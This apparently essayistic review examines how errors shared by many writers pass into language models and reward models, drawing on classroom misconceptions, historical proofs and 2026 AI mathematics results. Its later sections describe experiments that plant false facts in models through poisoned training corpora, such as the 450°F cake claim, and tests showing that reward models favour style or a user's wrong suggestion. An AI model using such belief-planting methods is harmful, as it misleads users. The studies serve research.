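Suppose that 40% of pupils compare decimals correctly, 40% always choose the longer one and 20% always choose the shorter one. If they are asked whether 4.8 or 4.63 is larger, 60% choose 4.8. If they are asked about 5.736 and 5.62, 80% choose 5.736. The majority is correct both times, although most pupils are following a wrong rule. A majority-vote reward would reward the correct answers here, but a third of the reasoning it rewarded on the first question would rely on the rule that shorter decimals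 are larger.

Many of these errors fade as people learn more mathematics, but De Bock, Van Dooren and their colleagues in Belgium studied one that can grow with instruction, the habit of treating every relation between quantities as proportional. In one problem, a farmer needs 8 hours to fertilise a square field with sides of 200 metres, and pupils have to work out how long a square field with sides of 600 metres will take. The second field has nine times the area, so the answer is 72 hours, but most of the younger secondary pupils they tested multiplied by three and answered 24.

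In another of their problems, two girls run around a track at the same speed, but one started later. When the later starter has run 5 laps, the other has run 15. When the later starter has run 30, the other has run 40, but a pupil who reasons proportionally will answer 90. Van Dooren and colleagues found in 2005 that proportional answers to problems like these became more common up to fifth grade, as children learned to reason proportionally, and less common from sixth grade on.

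This result makes it harder to filter a corpus for accuracy. Text by people with a little more schooling is usually more accurate, but on these problems it might contain more of the shared error. The filter would have to select text by people who know when proportional reasoning applies, not just how to do it.

Wrong rules, unlike slips, are predictable. Someone who knows that pupils subtract the smaller digit from the larger can predict which problems the class will get wrong, and can write a test in which the faulty rule and the correct one give different answers. The same should be possible for reward models if someone has already identified the faulty rule.

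### From what people believe to what text contains

A language model learns from what people write, and for some well-known errors this probably differs greatly from how people answer surveys.

In 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained the Monty Hall problem in *Parade* magazine and received about 10,000 letters, most of which rejected her correct solution. By her count, 92% of the letters from the general public disagreed with it, as did 65% of those from universities. Few of these letters were published, and those that were now appear mostly in articles that explain why the writers were wrong. A person who asked passers-by about the problem would get the wrong answer far more often than a person who read about it.

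People who fall for a puzzle have little reason to write about it, because it looks trivial to them. When Frederick asked participants what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem, those who had wrongly answered 10 cents estimated 92%, while those who had correctly answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Suppose 32 people in 100 know the right answer to a puzzle and are ten times as likely as the other 68 to write about it. About 82% of the resulting texts (320 out of 388) will then be correct, even though 68% of people are wrong.

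Frederick's estimates also allow a rough test of the surprisingly popular rule from Prelec and colleagues, which selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If those who answered 10 cents expected 92% of people to agree with them, and those who answered 5 cents expected 38% to say 10 cents, then in a group where 32% are right the average prediction for 10 cents is about 75%. The actual share is about 68%, so the rule correctly selects 5 cents. With the same estimates, it would succeed in any group where more than about 17% of people solve the puzzle. (This combines figures from different samples and assumes that everyone gives one of the two answers.)

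Readers may not absorb a correct explanation, so their beliefs can differ from what is written for a long time. Many people stick to the answer of 10 cents even when they see simple arithmetic that contradicts it. Seeing the puzzles again helps very little. People who took Frederick's test more than once in the autumn of 2014 improved by an average of 0.024 puzzles per further attempt.

Errors that are common in classrooms may be rare in published text because schoolchildren publish very little. The corpus contains many subtractions worked by textbook authors and teachers, but few exercise books. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often a mistake appears in text from its 84% rate among sixth-graders. The reversal error is more likely to be common in text, since engineering students go on to write reports and code. Some teaching also encourages this error. When teachers explain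 that *a* stands for apples, pupils can come to read 6S as "six students" instead of six times the number of students, and 6S = P then looks like a reasonable way to write "six students for each professor".

A mistake can also be common in texts that use a piece of maths in passing, even when articles about that maths are almost entirely correct. An article about why people wrongly scale areas in proportion to lengths will state the correct rule. A gardening guide may make the mistake by telling readers to buy three times as much fertiliser for a lawn three times as wide and three times as long, and nobody adds a correction because the guide is about gardening. A reward model that scores a new word problem may draw on both kinds of text.

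A program that counts answers by searching for "10 cents" would count a page that says "many people answer 10 cents, but this is wrong" as support for that answer. A language model can learn from the context that the author is rejecting the answer, but the page still trains it to write the tempting argument fluently.

A useful count of errors in a corpus would have to separate assertions from quotations, find passages where the author uses the mistaken rule without stating it, and decide whether reposted pages count once or many times. Without such a count, we can't convert survey rates into shares of text. Survey rates do show which questions might have a shared error that is common in writing, and roughly how attractive the error is to someone who hasn't been warned about it.

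Language models offer some indirect evidence. The late GPT-3 model that Hagendorff and Fabi tested gave the tempting answer to their new puzzles even more often than people give it to the original. If most text about the bat and ball is correct, that text evidently taught the model little that it could apply to rice cookers and food processors. Thousands of ordinary exercises where subtraction is correct may have taught it to subtract one number from the other. This is only one interpretation, because the model was also much weaker at reasoning than its successors, which could explain its errors. Newer models are a poor gauge of the corpus too, because their later training reduces common misconceptions.

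### A proof that experts accepted for eleven years

Expert writing should contain fewer of these errors, but a wrong argument can survive in published mathematics too. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a gap in it.

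Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. Kempe then had to free one of the four for the missing country.

Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. A chain starts at the red neighbour and includes every red or green country connected to it through countries of those two colours. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and leaves red for the missing country. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow neighbour,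 so swapping blue and yellow along it leaves blue for the missing country. This part of the proof is correct.

With five neighbours, two may have the same colour, and Kempe then sometimes needed two swaps, each relying on a different wall. Either swap works by itself, but the two walls can cross, and then the first swap may change colours in the wall the second relies on. Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's two swaps fail.

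The four color theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. An outcome reward that checked only Kempe's conclusion would therefore have given his proof full marks. A process reward might also have missed the error, which lies in how two swaps interact, because each swap closely resembles one that was valid a page earlier.

It isn't clear how many experts checked the proof during the eleven years it was accepted, so its acceptance may not be strong evidence that experts can make the same error together. If only a few read it closely and the others relied on them, then only those few missed the error independently.

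Kempe's flawed proof of a true claim may be typical. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that when a proof turns out to be flawed, the claim still seems to be true much more often than false. The way errors come to light probably doesn't fully explain this pattern. A false theorem will eventually contradict something else, which prompts people to look for the mistake, whereas a flawed proof of a true theorem can go unnoticed indefinitely. If anything, then, false claims should be overrepresented among the known cases. Expert consensus may therefore be a better guide to whether a conclusion is true than to whether the argument for it is sound.

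### What mathematicians expected before 2026

Mathematicians also hold many unproved beliefs, and in 2026 AI systems settled a large number of them in a short time. Some were wrong, including one about how quickly a computer can multiply.

The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. After further improvements, Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about n log n in work published in 2021 (Harvey, 2026, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*). Most people in the field believed that this was the limit.

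In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that needs only about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is a very small positive number. Harvey remarks that mathematicians had expected most of the other surprising results in the release to be true, but not this one. The field had now twice wrongly believed that no faster method existed for the same problem.

In the first version of the paper, ε was 2⁻¹⁸². Even for numbers with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ digits, far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, the factor (log n)^ε differs from 1 by only about one part in 10⁵⁴. No experiment on a real computer could have shown that the old belief was wrong, so the only way to discover the mistake was to find a proof, whereas someone who answers 10 cents can find theirs by adding two prices.

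Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes several other results from the same release, and they show how unevenly expert opinion had performed.

- On whether programs with very little memory gain anything from making random choices, nobody had seriously doubted the answer (no), and it was correct.
- The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate solution is extremely hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted it, though many colleagues did. It is true.
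- The Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, asks whether a quantum computer can carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it can consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most people who had thought about it expected the answer to be no, but it is yes.

Another reversal came in November. Computer scientists had long conjectured that multiplying two n × n matrices, which contain n² numbers each, takes only slightly more than n² steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4. Experts had been too pessimistic about multiplying whole numbers and too optimistic about multiplying matrices, so a judge couldn't have corrected for both mistakes by always assuming that problems are easier than experts think, or always assuming they are harder.

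Experts' reactions to these proofs also suggest that rewarding familiar reasoning may penalize correct proofs. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz thought it was horribly written, full of irrelevant citations and built on a bizarre new code unlike the ones researchers normally use, and compared it to the work of aliens. The release included a machine-checked certificate for the proof, but a reward model that had learned from experts' first impressions would probably have given the proof a very low score.

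How strange an argument seems also depends on the reader. Harvey, one of the few people who understand the 2021 algorithm in detail, spent two weeks on the new multiplication paper and could follow only a small fraction of it. Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, seemed to understand all of it within minutes and could answer detailed questions. An AI judge might therefore be less put off by an unusual proof than a human judge, unless its training has taught it to imitate human reactions.

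Rare arguments can also become common quickly once people know they work. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the Unit Distance Conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique and disproved another major conjecture a week later. A reward computed from older text would not have reflected that success.

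### Why famous mistakes give no base rate

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples (specific cases that show a general claim to be false) among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. This share may not be a reliable estimate of how often mathematicians are wrong when they agree.

A conjecture is a statement that somebody thought worth investigating, and its author may have been unsure of it, so this figure doesn't show that expert consensus is wrong about a fifth of the time. Some conjectures divide the field, as the Unique Games Conjecture did, and others attract few opinions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists the refutations of a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's and another that was 30 years old, but their ages don't indicate how many people believed them.

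Researchers may fail to beat a bound for decades without agreeing that it can't be beaten. The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, dates from 1965 and also takes about n log n steps. Aaronson describes that figure as a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that it had long been an open question whether the logarithm was necessary.

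Counting counterexamples can also miss mistaken beliefs. For example, a faster multiplication algorithm overturned a consensus without being a counterexample in the usual sense. Leech and colleagues also put general proofs, including proofs that a universal statement is false, in a separate category. The share of counterexamples could therefore be higher or lower than the share of beliefs that were wrong.

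The problems the model settled may also differ from those it didn't. According to Leech and colleagues, it attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. False conjectures may be easier to settle, because one counterexample is enough, or harder, because people have already tried the obvious ones. All of the problems were also open, meaning that existing methods had failed to resolve them. Most of the mathematics in a corpus concerns questions that people settled long ago, so a success rate on open problems is very weak evidence about it.

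Stories like Kempe's have a similar defect. Historians write about accepted proofs that failed and hardly ever about the thousands that held up, so the stories don't show how often accepted proofs fail. Ten famous mistakes could come from a thousand accepted results or from a million. Histories also leave out errors that nobody has found, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

A meaningful rate would require a list of questions chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a record of what experts believed about each one before it was answered. The proofs of 2026 could have provided this data if someone had polled mathematicians on all 4,000 problems beforehand. Someone could still run that poll on the problems that remain open.

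## Models trained on text that contains planted errors

Nobody knows how many texts in a real corpus contain a given mistake, so a model's answers can't show whether training copied the mistake at the rate it appeared or filtered some of it out. Researchers can instead write a corpus with a known number of planted errors, train a model on it, and measure how much probability the model gives to the correct version.

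### Falsehoods that models imitate

Interest in the question goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models that were already trained. It defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that has high likelihood under the model's training text. Fitting that text better should make such answers more common. A multiplication error doesn't count, because a better fit would remove it.

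Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, although they did better on similarly phrased questions that involved no misconception. Part of the gap between large and small models comes from the scoring, which counts vague or irrelevant answers as truthful, and small models gave more of them. The 58% score is weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions, because for about half of the test Lin and colleagues discarded any question that GPT-3 consistently got right.

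The trend with size did not last. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on a two-choice version released in 2025. But Namjoo and colleagues also trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, so a high score on this version may partly reflect style. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

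A model's accuracy also depends heavily on how the question is phrased. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on different wordings of the same questions. The median model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly under every wording and 76.6% correctly under at least one. Many models evidently contain both the misconception and the correct answer.

TruthfulQA can't separate copying from filtering, because nobody counted how often each falsehood appears in the training text.

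### A corpus with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) fixed that number in advance. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. Krestnikov used it to train small language models from scratch. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

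In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and another problem would have a different kind of error. In a second version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

To test whether a model favours correct solutions, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for a problem. The share is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigns to the correct solution and all the wrong ones. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only copies frequencies has a share of exactly 50%. A higher share means training filtered out some of the error.

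The more usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the model's preference for truth. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and the model can't predict which of them the corpus would contain. If half the corpus's solutions are correct, a model that copies the corpus perfectly gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. But when the correct solution is compared with any single wrong one, it takes 91% of the pair's combined probability (50 out of 55). It would win every such comparison, even though the model has no preference for truth. With N equally likely wrong solutions, the correct one takes N/(N + 1) of the pair's probability.

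The 86-million-parameter model had a share of 59.0% against random errors. The same model seemed much better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones in the pairwise test, where the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons. Smaller models did not favor correct solutions on this corpus. Krestnikov repeated the experiment with a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. The effect appeared in smaller models this time, and in the largest model it was almost the same as on the first corpus.

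| Parameters | Share, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, one false rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't do the arithmetic spreads probability over wrong results whatever the corpus contains, so the low figures in the first column don't mean that small models prefer errors. In a related check, models were trained on a corpus with no false rule, where the ideal share is 100%. A 3.5-million-parameter model reached 64.1%, and an 86-million-parameter model reached 99.7%. The experiment could therefore have missed a weak preference for truth in the smallest models.

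When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, since shorter texts tend to have higher likelihood and the false solutions were slightly shorter. So training filtered out some of the random errors but none of the consistent ones.

### What splitting does for a judge

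When support is split among different wrong answers, it is hard to tell whether a model prefers truth. But the split helps a judge that only has to rank answers, just as the correct answer wins a vote more easily when voters make different mistakes.

The type of error also affects the solutions models write. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions by always choosing the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Even the 3.5-million-parameter models differed, solving 31.1% and 20.8% respectively.

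Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory behind this in *Transcendence*. If every source covers the same questions, a model that copies them perfectly gets their average score, so it can never beat the best of them. A model that instead chooses the most probable answer is in effect taking a majority vote among the sources, which can beat all of them. They trained one model on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues found that the method works only if the players make different mistakes.

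Factual errors can split in the same way. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 writers who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and got the rest wrong independently. A model trained on their text was right more than 80% of the time when set to give its most probable answer.

Abreu and colleagues don't expect this to happen often with real misconceptions, since non-experts tend to share them. They describe another way for a model to improve on its sources, which works if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 40% in the other's, averaging 65% across the two. If the lawyer writes nine in ten legal texts and the doctor writes nine in ten medical texts, even a model that only copies what they write is right 85% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4).

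Models can favor the correct solution over any single wrong one even when random errors far outnumber correct solutions in the training text. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with four different random errors for each correct solution. Copying the corpus proportions would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the models gave them 36.1%. Each problem had about eight possible wrong solutions, so if the remaining 64% was spread fairly evenly, each wrong solution got about 8%.

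A small majority of training solutions is enough to make a model favor a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of cases. When 80% followed it, the model did so in 90% of cases.

### False rules that a model can learn

In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Krestnikov reported that the preference for truth appears at every model size and grows as the false system becomes more complicated to describe. Krestnikov withdrew both claims in the November 2026 version, but the first version's abstract still circulates.

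Part of the evidence for the second claim came from corpora with several false rules, where each wrong solution followed one of them at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from about 79% to 90%, but its share of the probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Each false solution did worse in the comparisons only because the false solutions split their probability among more rules. The rise in pairwise success therefore doesn't show that a mix of false rules was less convincing to the models than a single rule.

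Whether a model can predict the error does seem to matter. Krestnikov tested this by keeping the list of possible wrong answers the same (about 17 per problem) and changing how the wrong answer was chosen from it. In one condition the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how much to add to the correct answer. If a 3 meant "add 4", for instance, the answer to every problem with a 3 in that place would be 4 too high. A model can learn this rule, just as it could learn the faulty procedures that schoolchildren follow in subtraction.

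A model with 474 million parameters had a share of 54.9% with random choice, about 5 points above the copying level, and 43.4% with the learnable rule, about 7 points below it. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The gap between random and learnable errors persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

The low figure of 43.4% may reflect poor arithmetic as well as a pull toward the false rule, and Krestnikov says that the saved results can't separate the two. In a direct comparison with the false answer that the corpus would have used, the correct answer still had about 64% of the probability. Together, the two figures imply roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for that false answer, and the remaining third for wrong answers that the rule would not have produced for that problem. A model that had fully learned the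 corpus would have put 50% on the correct answer and 50% on that false answer.

One consistent false rule did less well, in a separate experiment that left the rest of each derivation correct. The share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the result, but perhaps the correct steps around the error made it easier to detect. Another experiment is consistent with this. When Krestnikov added checks that tied the results of a false rule to other kinds of problem, the correct solution won between 60% and 71% of comparisons, up from about half, but Krestnikov did not measure the share there.

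Ordinary text is harder to study. Krestnikov altered names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a fixed scheme that always replaced a given name with the same other name. Under the fixed scheme, the true paragraph won 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the models did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. Under random replacement it won about 70%, but a model that copied its training text perfectly would have preferred it in nearly every comparison, so the 70% is not evidence of a preference for truth. The share is not a useful measure here, because a single name had some 2,800 possible replacements and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia had a share of 5.6%.

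The only replications so far appear to be Krestnikov's own larger runs. The type of network may matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older design had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, too close to 50% to count as an effect. Most of the corpora were half correct and half wrong, with program-generated errors, while real misconceptions come in every proportion and in many wordings. The models had no later training, and none was used to judge another model. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems, which are far larger.

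### Planting errors in larger models

Other researchers have planted false statements in models that had already learned the true ones. This differs from Krestnikov's design because the new text has to compete with everything the model was trained on before.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts. Each fact had one false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27% to 33% when half was false, and over 55% when 90% or more was false. Between a quarter and a third of their answers matched neither version. Of the answers that matched one, very roughly 10%, 43% and 86% were false at the three levels, close to the proportions of false text. This is as one would expect from copying when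 every question has a single wrong answer. The models' earlier knowledge of the facts seems to have protected them very little.

Models can also come to rely on a planted falsehood when they reason. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The model then used 450°F when writing code for an oven and when estimating bakeries' maintenance costs. It usually kept such beliefs when another model argued against them or when the researchers told it that its training had included something false.

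Slocum and colleagues also had a 32-billion-parameter model reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but this hardly helped. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice and still answered 450°F. A judge that shares an error with the text it scores may therefore keep that error even when it reasons at length.

Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This fits the idea that errors are easier to remove when they contradict much of what a model has learned. Many shared errors in mathematics contradict very little until someone checks the answer, so they are probably more like the cake example than the gravity one.

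A model that repeats a false claim doesn't always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models then gave the planted answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, they chose the planted option only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matched true documents. A judge's answers to direct questions are therefore a poor predictor of how it will score.

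### Clues about who is writing

Unlike Krestnikov's problems, real text contains many clues about who wrote it. Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models use these clues. On this account, writers who tend to be accurate also share other features, such as a formal style, and a model learns to group them into a truthful "persona". It can then infer from the context whether the writer is likely to be accurate, and continue the text accordingly. If so, a correct answer that is rare in the corpus overall can still be the most likely one when the context suggests an accurate writer.

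Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial arithmetic, in which each equation began with its writer's name and every operation had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some writers were accurate about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. A small model trained on it gave mostly true answers when it continued for an accurate writer, even on an operation it had never seen that writer use. In another corpus, each writer was accurate about different operations. A model trained on this corpus also saw the true meaning of every operation, but it gave false answers for the most accurate writer on an operation it hadn't seen that writer use. It imitated the most similar writer in the corpus, who was wrong about that operation. A model therefore learns more easily from a correct minority when the same people are right about many things.

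They also found that the model computed both the true and the false answer internally, whichever writer it was imitating. Later training may therefore only have to change which answer the model selects. This could explain how such training reduces misconceptions without teaching the model many new facts.

Their evidence from ordinary language is weaker. They trained Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot, on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. But they point out that the correct answer to many of these questions is "no". The later audit by Namjoo and colleagues found that negation was the most informative surface feature. On a separate set of misconceptions, the same training raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so training did affect answers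 to new questions, though the effect was clearer when the training answers were false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way such a distinction could arise. A very small model can develop an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones when true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Detecting that the previous statement was false helps the model predict the next one.

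These clues help against mistakes that mostly come from careless writers. They help much less with an error that reliable writers share, such as Kempe's proof while mathematicians accepted it, because the surrounding text is accurate and well written. They could also count against a correct argument that first appears where unreliable writers usually post.

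## Tests of what reward models and AI judges score

Researchers can test a finished reward model without knowing what was in its corpus by changing one thing in the input and measuring how much the score changes. If they change only the wording and the score changes, the model is responding to style. This doesn't show whether the model also favours shared errors, because people can word a common mistake in many ways, and a correct argument can sound strange. Most published tests are about style, so any conclusions about shared errors have to be inferred from them.

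### Solutions without their questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question and gave four open reward models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, only the solution. A separate language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the one the reward model scored highest counted as the answer. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

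| Reward model | No reward model | Question shown | Question deleted | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores steps, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question lowered performance by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points. A fairer measure is how much of the reward models' original benefit remained, and the four models kept between 71% and 93% of it without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and little on whether it answers the question.

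A more charitable explanation is that a written solution usually restates the figures it uses, so a reader can often work out the question. The candidates also all answered the same question, and a reader can spot an arithmetic slip without seeing that question.

Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers in the question and left the solution alone. The scores changed a lot, most of all on school arithmetic. A perfect judge would change its scores too, because a solution that was right for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones. Together with the losses from showing the wrong question, this suggests that the models compare the solution with the question when the question is provided.

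The worry about coherence is most serious when a solution misreads the question. Someone who takes "costs $1.00 more than the ball" to mean "costs $1.00" can write that the bat costs $1.00, the pair costs $1.10, and so the ball costs 10 cents. This argument is internally consistent, so a judge that ignored the question would have to accept it. It would also have to accept faultless algebra that starts from 6S = P. Xu and colleagues did not sort the wrong solutions by how common their mistakes were, so their results don't show whether a reward model that sees the question would catch errors like these.

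### Familiar words and familiar models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked at familiarity in single words. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

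Words that are more frequent in English tended to score higher. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Because positive words are also more frequent in general, Christian and colleagues controlled for each word's sentiment. The effect then remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore probably explains much of the frequency effect in the positive questions. It is a less likely explanation for the result for "worst", and Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherit some of that effect from the language models they are built on.

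Word frequency is far from decisive even here. One of the ten models gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word a writer coined in 2012. A preference for common words would also do little to separate the two solutions to the bat-and-ball problem, since both use almost only common words.

A reward model may also favour the style of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mention a finding by Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark RewardBench 2, that reward models rank text from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Fein and colleagues then measured something more general. For a response y to a prompt x, they computed how predictable the response is to a language model m, per byte of text:

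s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

They subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other language models, so the result is high when a response is more typical of m than of the others. Across five reward models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so reward models penalised some styles and favoured others.

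Because of the subtraction, the measure is zero when every language model finds an argument equally predictable. The test therefore detects differences in what models find predictable, and would miss a mistake that all of them had learned from the same corpus. Its weak correlations are no evidence that reward models are free of shared errors.

Two other experiments by Fein and colleagues show more directly that something other than correctness can decide a ranking. In one, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The content of the answers hadn't changed, so the drop was purely an effect of style.

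The other experiment used only questions on which a reward model had given the correct answer its highest score, and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The five models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This is closer to a preference for error than to a preference for style, because the models had ranked the correct answer first before the user's opinion was added. It is still only an analogy for corpus consensus, since a user's suggestion is visible in the prompt and a common belief in the corpus is not.

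### A taste for predictable text

Studies of predictability come nearer to the corpus, because text that resembles the corpus is what a language model finds easy to predict. In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. The 2025 study of human annotators by Zhang and colleagues, who found a preference for more probable responses of equal correctness, gave this preference the name typicality bias. A simple way to write such a bias is

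r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π(y | x),

where q is the quality that the annotator perceives, π is a language model's probability for the response, and α is the strength of the bias. (The endogenous reward of Li and colleagues has the second term without the first.)

Suppose α is 0.5 and a common wrong solution is ten times as probable as a rare correct one. The wrong solution then gets a bonus of 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15. If the annotator notices the mistake and the correct solution's quality is 3 points higher, the correct solution still scores 1.85 higher overall. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the annotator chooses it 86% of the time, compared with 95% without the bias. But if the annotator doesn't notice the mistake and the two solutions seem equally good, the annotator chooses the wrong one 76% of the time.

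So a modest typicality bias does limited damage when people can see that a solution is wrong. The bias matters most for mistakes that readers share, where q doesn't counteract it. The formula also doesn't separate familiar wording from a familiar idea, because both raise π.

If human preferences have this bias, training on them might pass it on to judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this by following two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of their later training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs from the other family. The writing did become more predictable. Measured by an outside model, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the original model's, and the trained Zephyr models' were 24% to 25% less.

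*Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared judges on which of two stories was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, but the data don't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

This is good evidence against one way judges might acquire the bias, at least in 7-billion-parameter models judging fiction. It conflicts with Wataoka's result less than it may seem to, because it measures what later training adds, and the original OLMo-2 model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories before that training.

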